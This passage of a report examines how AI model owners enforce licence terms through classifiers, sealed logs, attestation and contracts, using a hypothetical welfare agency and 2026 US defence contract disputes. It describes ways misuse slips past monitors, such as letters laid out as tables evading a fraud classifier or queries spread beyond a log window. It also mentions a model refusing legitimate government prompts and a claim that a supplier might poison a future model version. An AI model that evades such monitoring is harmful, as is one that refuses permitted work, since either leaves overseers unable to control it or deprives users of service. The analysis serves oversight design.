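OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing will look for patterns across interactions, and customers who use it must set up storage they control. For one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity restrictions, Google Cloud may keep logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. It analyses patterns using anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments of text. One person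 may control several accounts if their prompts share many fragments.

At the agency, this kind of analysis could help detect violations of the terms on fraud and tracking. It might reveal an investigator who asks 500 small questions about one claimant, or three accounts that each request a different part of the same scam. It could miss someone who spreads the questions over a period longer than the window.

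Sending warnings only to the customer works well when the wrongdoer is an employee or a thief with a stolen password, but badly when the customer's managers are responsible. If the head of the fraud department orders unlawful tracking, the warnings may go to that same department. For the fifth term, the monitor should also send warnings to someone outside the agency, such as a data protection regulator.

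### Three failures at the agency

Suppose the agency uses threshold A for its fraud classifier and that 100 of its million daily requests seek fraudulent messages. On a normal day, the classifier misses five of them. An auditor sends 20 test requests a day, similar to the known kinds of fraud, and about one gets an answer. Suppose also that one missed request in 100 eventually leads to a complaint from outside, perhaps from a claimant or a bank. Three things then go wrong at different times:

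- A routing bug in a new image stops all requests from reaching the classifier.
- Somebody editing the classifier's written policy deletes the paragraph on impersonating official bodies. The miss rate rises to 40 per cent, while false alarms stay about the same.
- Employees learn that the classifier overlooks letters laid out as tables, and the miss rate again rises to 40 per cent.

| Situation | Blocks a day, excluding tests | Tests answered, out of 20 | Complaints from outside |
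|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,095 | 1 | One every 20 days |
| Routing bug | 0 | 20 | One a day |
| Deleted paragraph | 1,060 | 8 | Two every five days |
| Letters laid out as tables | 1,060 | 1 | Two every five days |

The block count reveals the routing bug on the first day. The agency's staff might not report the bug, because they would see only that the system had stopped interrupting them. But the count is a poor way to detect the other two failures. Even if blocks were independent chance events, the daily total would typically vary by about 33, so a fall of 35 would not stand out. A public holiday could easily cause a larger fall.

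If the auditor investigates whenever four or more of the 20 test requests get an answer, the auditor has about a 98 per cent chance of noticing the deleted paragraph on the first day. On a normal day, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.6 per cent, which amounts to roughly six a year.

Neither method detects the letters laid out as tables, because the auditor has not thought to test that layout. The first evidence, which may come several weeks later, is from a claimant who still has the letter and whose bank reports a theft. An investigator then has the text but does not know whether the agency's model wrote it.

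A sealed log can help here without exposing everybody's requests. Software inside the TEE can search for answers that closely resemble the letter and report only whether there is a match and its date. Two key holders can then open the matching record. If logs are kept for only 30 days, a complaint that arrives after 45 days comes too late, so the agency might keep fraud-related records for 90 days. Once the investigator has found the trick, the auditor can add letters laid out as tables to the next day's tests.

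## Handling the terms that software cannot check

An auditor can add letters laid out as tables to the next day's tests, but no test request will reveal whether a caseworker read a claimant's file before stopping a payment. Three of the agency's terms, on prescribing questions, tracking and human review, depend on facts of this kind. For each of these terms, whoever drafts the licence has four choices, best considered in this order:

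1. Replace the term with a substitute condition, meaning a checkable restriction used in its place.
2. Require a credential or a signed declaration from somebody who knows the missing fact.
3. Leave the term as a promise, with a remedy if the agency breaks it.
4. Drop the term.

The measured code can enforce a substitute condition by itself. It can check who signed a credential or declaration, but not whether the contents are true, and it cannot enforce a promise. One term may need several of these treatments, because a substitute condition usually covers only part of what the original term forbids.

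### Substitute conditions for three of the agency's terms

| Term | Possible substitute | What it over-blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Only licensed clinicians ask prescribing questions | Without a clinician's credential, the software refuses any request that mentions a dose, such as "5 mg" | Caseworkers summarising medical reports | Questions without a dose, such as which of two drugs is safer in pregnancy |
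| 5. No tracking without a legal basis | The model's search tool returns only the people, dates and record types listed in a signed warrant | Searches for missing people, and tracking that a statute allows without a warrant | Records that an investigator pastes in from another system |
| 6. A person reviews every benefits decision | The software holds back each decision letter until a named reviewer has had the file open for two minutes and signed | Emergency payments and routine yearly increases | Reviewers who open the file and look at something else, and letters written without the model |

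The dose rule catches the receptionist who asks how many 5 mg tablets to give, but it also blocks many permitted requests. Suppose people without a clinician's credential send 6,000 requests a day that mention a dose, and 100 of these are prescribing questions. The rule then blocks the other 5,900 too, nearly six times as many permitted requests as the fraud classifier blocks at threshold A. The agency could exempt text from uploaded medical reports, but a receptionist could then type the question into a document and upload it.

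The substitute for the tracking term restricts data instead of requests. If the search tool withholds payment records, the model has little evidence of where a claimant has been, however the investigator phrases the question. But the rule also blocks lawful work, such as when a claimant with dementia goes missing and the agency may be legally entitled to check their latest card payments but have no time to get a warrant.

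The review term depends heavily on its minimum time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The group argues that an operator with less time than that may become a rubber stamp. A caseworker who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes spends 15 seconds on each and would pass a five-second test. With a two-minute minimum and only one file open at a time, the same forty approvals would take at least 80 minutes. But if the agency makes 30,000 benefits decisions a day, reviewing each for two minutes would take 1,000 hours of work a day. The agency might waive the minimum for yearly increases and accept that nobody will study those closely.

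Because these conditions are deliberately too strict, the licence should state that triggering one is not a breach. For example, a caseworker who triggers one by mentioning a dose has done nothing wrong.

### Credentials and signed declarations

For prescribing questions, the parties have to decide how long a clinician's credential from the medical register lasts. If it lasts a day, a clinician whom the medical board suspends on Monday morning can keep asking questions until Tuesday. Limiting it to ten minutes shortens that delay, but then an overnight fault at the register locks out every clinician. Even a valid credential shows only whose account is in use, so if a doctor leaves a session open on a shared computer, anyone who passes by can use it.

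No register can certify that a search for a claimant's whereabouts is lawful, but the investigator could declare its legal basis before the tool returns any records. The options would be a warrant, a named statute, the claimant's consent or an emergency, and the investigator would sign the choice with a personal key. This would let searches for missing people go ahead, removing much of the over-blocking under the warrant rule, but it would also let through investigators who lie about the basis.

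Signed declarations make a false statement traceable to a named person, and an auditor can check them. If 5 per cent of declarations are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false declaration. Some investigators who would run a doubtful search may hesitate to sign a false statement about it, particularly if every emergency declaration triggers a notice to the data protection regulator.

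A reviewer's signature on a benefits decision is also a declaration, and the agency can test whether the reviewer read the file before signing. It could plant a deliberate error in one recommendation out of every 200, hold back the resulting letters, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a planted error recommends stopping a payment because the claimant has died, but the file contains a letter the claimant wrote last week. A reviewer who approves that recommendation has not read the file. The test gives better evidence of reading than a timer does, at least until reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors.

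### What to leave as a promise and what to drop

Part of each term still depends on the agency's promises. It has to promise that its investigators' declarations are true, and that its reviewers have the time and authority to reject a recommendation. The licence should specify who decides whether the agency has broken a promise, what evidence counts, and what happens next. For tracking, a regulator or court should decide, since a software company is poorly placed to rule on a welfare agency's statutory powers.

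Ending the licence, the obvious remedy, is not a very believable threat, because it would stop a service that handles a million requests a day and make claimants suffer for what one investigator did. Smaller remedies are easier to use. After unlawful tracking, the owner could approve only images in which the fraud department's search tool is switched off, until the agency has retrained its staff. If reviewers approve too many planted errors, the agency could have to review again every decision made since they last passed the test.

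Dropping a term makes sense when the promise would add little, and the prescribing term is the best candidate of the three. It forbids a nurse or receptionist from asking whether a dose looks too high, a question that may catch a doctor's mistake. The parties could replace it with a requirement that a clinician approve any dose before a patient receives it. The tracking and review terms are worth keeping even if the law already requires both, because a breach of the licence lets the owner act without waiting for a prosecutor.

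### Three American defence arrangements

Three AI companies faced similar choices in 2026 in dealing with the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense), which wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. All three say they oppose using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

OpenAI combined technical limits with contract wording. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Department can reach the models only through the cloud, OpenAI chooses and runs the safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that the Department does not cross three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

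That claim is too strong, although running the classifiers gives OpenAI far more control than the agency's model owner has. After criticism, OpenAI and the Department added wording under which nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, but a classifier cannot observe intentions. If an analyst asks the model to find everyone who visited two particular addresses, and the results include Americans, a classifier can't tell from the text whether the analyst was looking for foreign agents. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness as the agency's review term, because a person approves or rejects the decision after the model has answered.

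Google's reported limits consist almost entirely of contract wording. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that under the agreement Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Department. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that if a safeguard prevents the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage". Even a flawless attestation of such a deployment could cover only the filters that the customer had not yet asked Google to loosen.

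Anthropic kept two bans in its contracts, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, with no technical means of enforcing either. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls them "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, has a safeguard that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

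| | OpenAI | Google, as reported | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Cloud-only access; classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Filters that Google adjusts at the government's request | The model's training; risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
| Limits in wording | No intentional domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | The technology "should not be used for" either purpose without appropriate oversight | Outright bans on both uses |
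| What the company can do about a breach | End the contract | No veto over lawful uses | Cannot see a breach or shut down a deployed model |

Classifiers that OpenAI runs can at least catch an analyst who states a forbidden purpose, whereas Anthropic would not see the prompt. It therefore seems too harsh to call OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly did to staff. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses may weaken the assurances in the published part.

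Nothing public suggests that any of the three arrangements relies on remote attestation. In Anthropic's case, attestation could have given the Department evidence that the model in use was the one it had tested, but not that the tested model had no hidden behaviour.

### Whether autonomous weapons need a model outside the cloud

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require "edge deployment", or running the model on or near the weapon. Limiting access to the cloud therefore serves as a substitute for banning such weapons, but it blocks some permitted uses and fails to stop some prohibited ones.

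The argument works for some weapons. A drone that has to choose a target after an enemy has jammed its radio cannot contact a data centre. A gun that must hit an incoming missile within a second or two probably cannot wait for a data centre to respond.

It fails when there is time and a working connection. Suppose a drone sends photographs to a data centre, the model picks a vehicle to strike, and ordinary software passes the coordinates to a missile that guides itself there. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that takes people out of the loop entirely and automates both selecting and engaging targets. This system fits that definition if nobody approves the strike. The model stays in the cloud throughout, and a ten-second delay hardly matters if the target is a parked truck.

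A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to embed in something like a drone. If so, a ban on edge deployment mostly forbids something nobody can do yet, and a weapon would most likely use one of these models through a remote connection.

OpenAI's other safeguards include classifiers, which might well flag a stream of requests to choose among vehicles in aerial photographs, but an officer who carefully reviews each choice could send the same requests. The contract does not solve this problem, because it requires human control of weapons only where a law, a regulation or the Department's own policy requires it. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published passages date the directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023 but give no date in the general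 reference to Department policy. The passage that cites the directive requires rigorous testing before deployment but does not require a person to approve each strike.

Cloud-only access also blocks harmless uses. A medic without a network connection cannot use the model to translate a patient's words, and a mechanic on a submarine cannot ask it about a faulty pump. A closer substitute for the ban would restrict which systems may receive the model's answers, excluding any that control weapons.

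### The government's case for any lawful use

According to the judge's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department maintains that it must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. A democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove the politicians who command the armed forces, and legislatures and courts can restrain them, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company.

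*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also raises a practical objection, the "operational uncertainty" that results when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. Emil Michael, the Department's chief negotiator with Anthropic, said the company would have required a real-time call whenever the Department wanted an exception to a ban. If that account is right, that requirement would have been unworkable in combat.

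The argument is weaker where the law permits things most people would not expect. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for any lawful use would allow agencies to use AI this way. Anthropic also accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, and offered to help it switch.

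The agency's tracking term forbids only tracking without a legal basis, so it is already consistent with the government's main point. An owner who wanted to forbid some lawful tracking would have to name it, for instance by banning the use of purchased location data. That narrower ban would also be easier to check, because the measured code could limit which databases the model's tools can reach.

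### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic refused the Department's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The Department did so under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before that court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin also blocked the government-wide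 ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But the ruling did not oblige the Department to accept Anthropic's terms, and Lin wrote that it remains free to choose its supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion in case 26-1049 at length. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it has no kill switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". They also rejected the retaliation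 claim, finding that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and she read them all as describing deceptive acts, which would exclude "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. On the majority's reading, a supplier that states its limits openly runs the same risk as one that hides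 them, which gives suppliers a reason to disclose less about their limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

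These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier. They do not settle whether Anthropic could have enforced its bans if the Department had broken them.

The agency's licence lets the model owner stop the service by refusing to renew a key, a power that Anthropic said it lacked. A government worried about a supplier's veto will object. The agency could ask for a fixed list of reasons for refusing a key, an independent custodian to apply the list, and the right to keep running the last approved image during a dispute. The owner would presumably want an exception for emergencies, such as stolen weights.

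### Whether a court would enforce the promises

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms that AI companies attach to their models. Their argument concerns American law as of 2024. A traditional software licence relies on copyright, but they think AI companies may have nothing to license, because copyright probably does not protect the text a model produces or the model's weights, which may be purely functional.

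The company could sue for breach of contract instead. However, some American courts hold that federal copyright law overrides contract terms that forbid copying material it leaves unprotected. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a stranger who finds a model's output online has no contractual duty to the company. Bans on building competing models are even weaker, since they may conflict with competition law. Laws against hacking and breaking copy protection offer limited help.

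Companies' own behaviour supports these doubts. By 2024 they had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. Good test cases existed, because people were using open image generators to make intimate images of others without consent, which almost all the licences forbade. San Francisco's city attorney did sue operators of websites that misused open models in this way, but relied on state law.

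The argument is much weaker against a negotiated licence like the agency's, because the agency is a known party that bargained over the terms and signed them. Henderson and Lemley note that the law treats access to unprotected information differently from copying it, and the agency is paying for access to weights that it cannot read. Its promises also have little to do with copying. A court that refused to enforce a ban on training rival models might still enforce a promise that a person will review benefits decisions. The rule that federal copyright law overrides some contracts is also American, so it may not apply in the agency's country.

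The agency's contractors are bound only if the agency makes them sign similar terms. The owner may also be unable to prove a loss, because if an investigator tracks a claimant unlawfully, the claimant is harmed and the owner may suffer only bad publicity. The licence should therefore specify remedies that don't depend on the owner's losses, such as disabling a tool or repeating reviews, and give claimants a way to complain to the auditor.

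Henderson and Lemley would prefer that statutes distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. Their view is closer to the Department of War's position than to Anthropic's, though they want legislatures to restrict the bad uses and don't assume existing law is enough.

### A licence duty in California that software can check

California's AI Transparency Act, in the 2024 text that Henderson and Lemley quote, requires the developers it covers to add hidden disclosures to AI-generated content so that people can identify and trace it. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to maintain the system's capability to include a disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed that capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The wording and dates now in force may differ, so anyone copying this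 model would need to check them.

The disclosure duty concerns what the software can do, so it belongs with terms about the deployment. If the developer puts the disclosure code in the measured image, a licensee who removes the code does not receive the key. The duty does not cover what happens to the content later, so a licensee does not breach it when a stranger strips the disclosure from a copy.

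The quoted text requires the developer to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and this deadline affects how often machines should renew their keys. A licensee might turn off the disclosures through a setting that the measurement did not cover, and the developer might find out just after the machine has renewed its key. With weekly renewal, the machine could then keep running for almost 168 hours. The text does not require the developer to switch off the machine by the deadline, but a developer that wants to do so could require renewal every 72 hours, which leaves a day to confirm the breach and withdraw permission.

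The agency could word part of its review term the same way, by promising to keep the function that holds back each letter until a reviewer signs. If the measured image includes that function, attestation can support the promise. Finding out whether the reviewers read the files would still require the planted errors.
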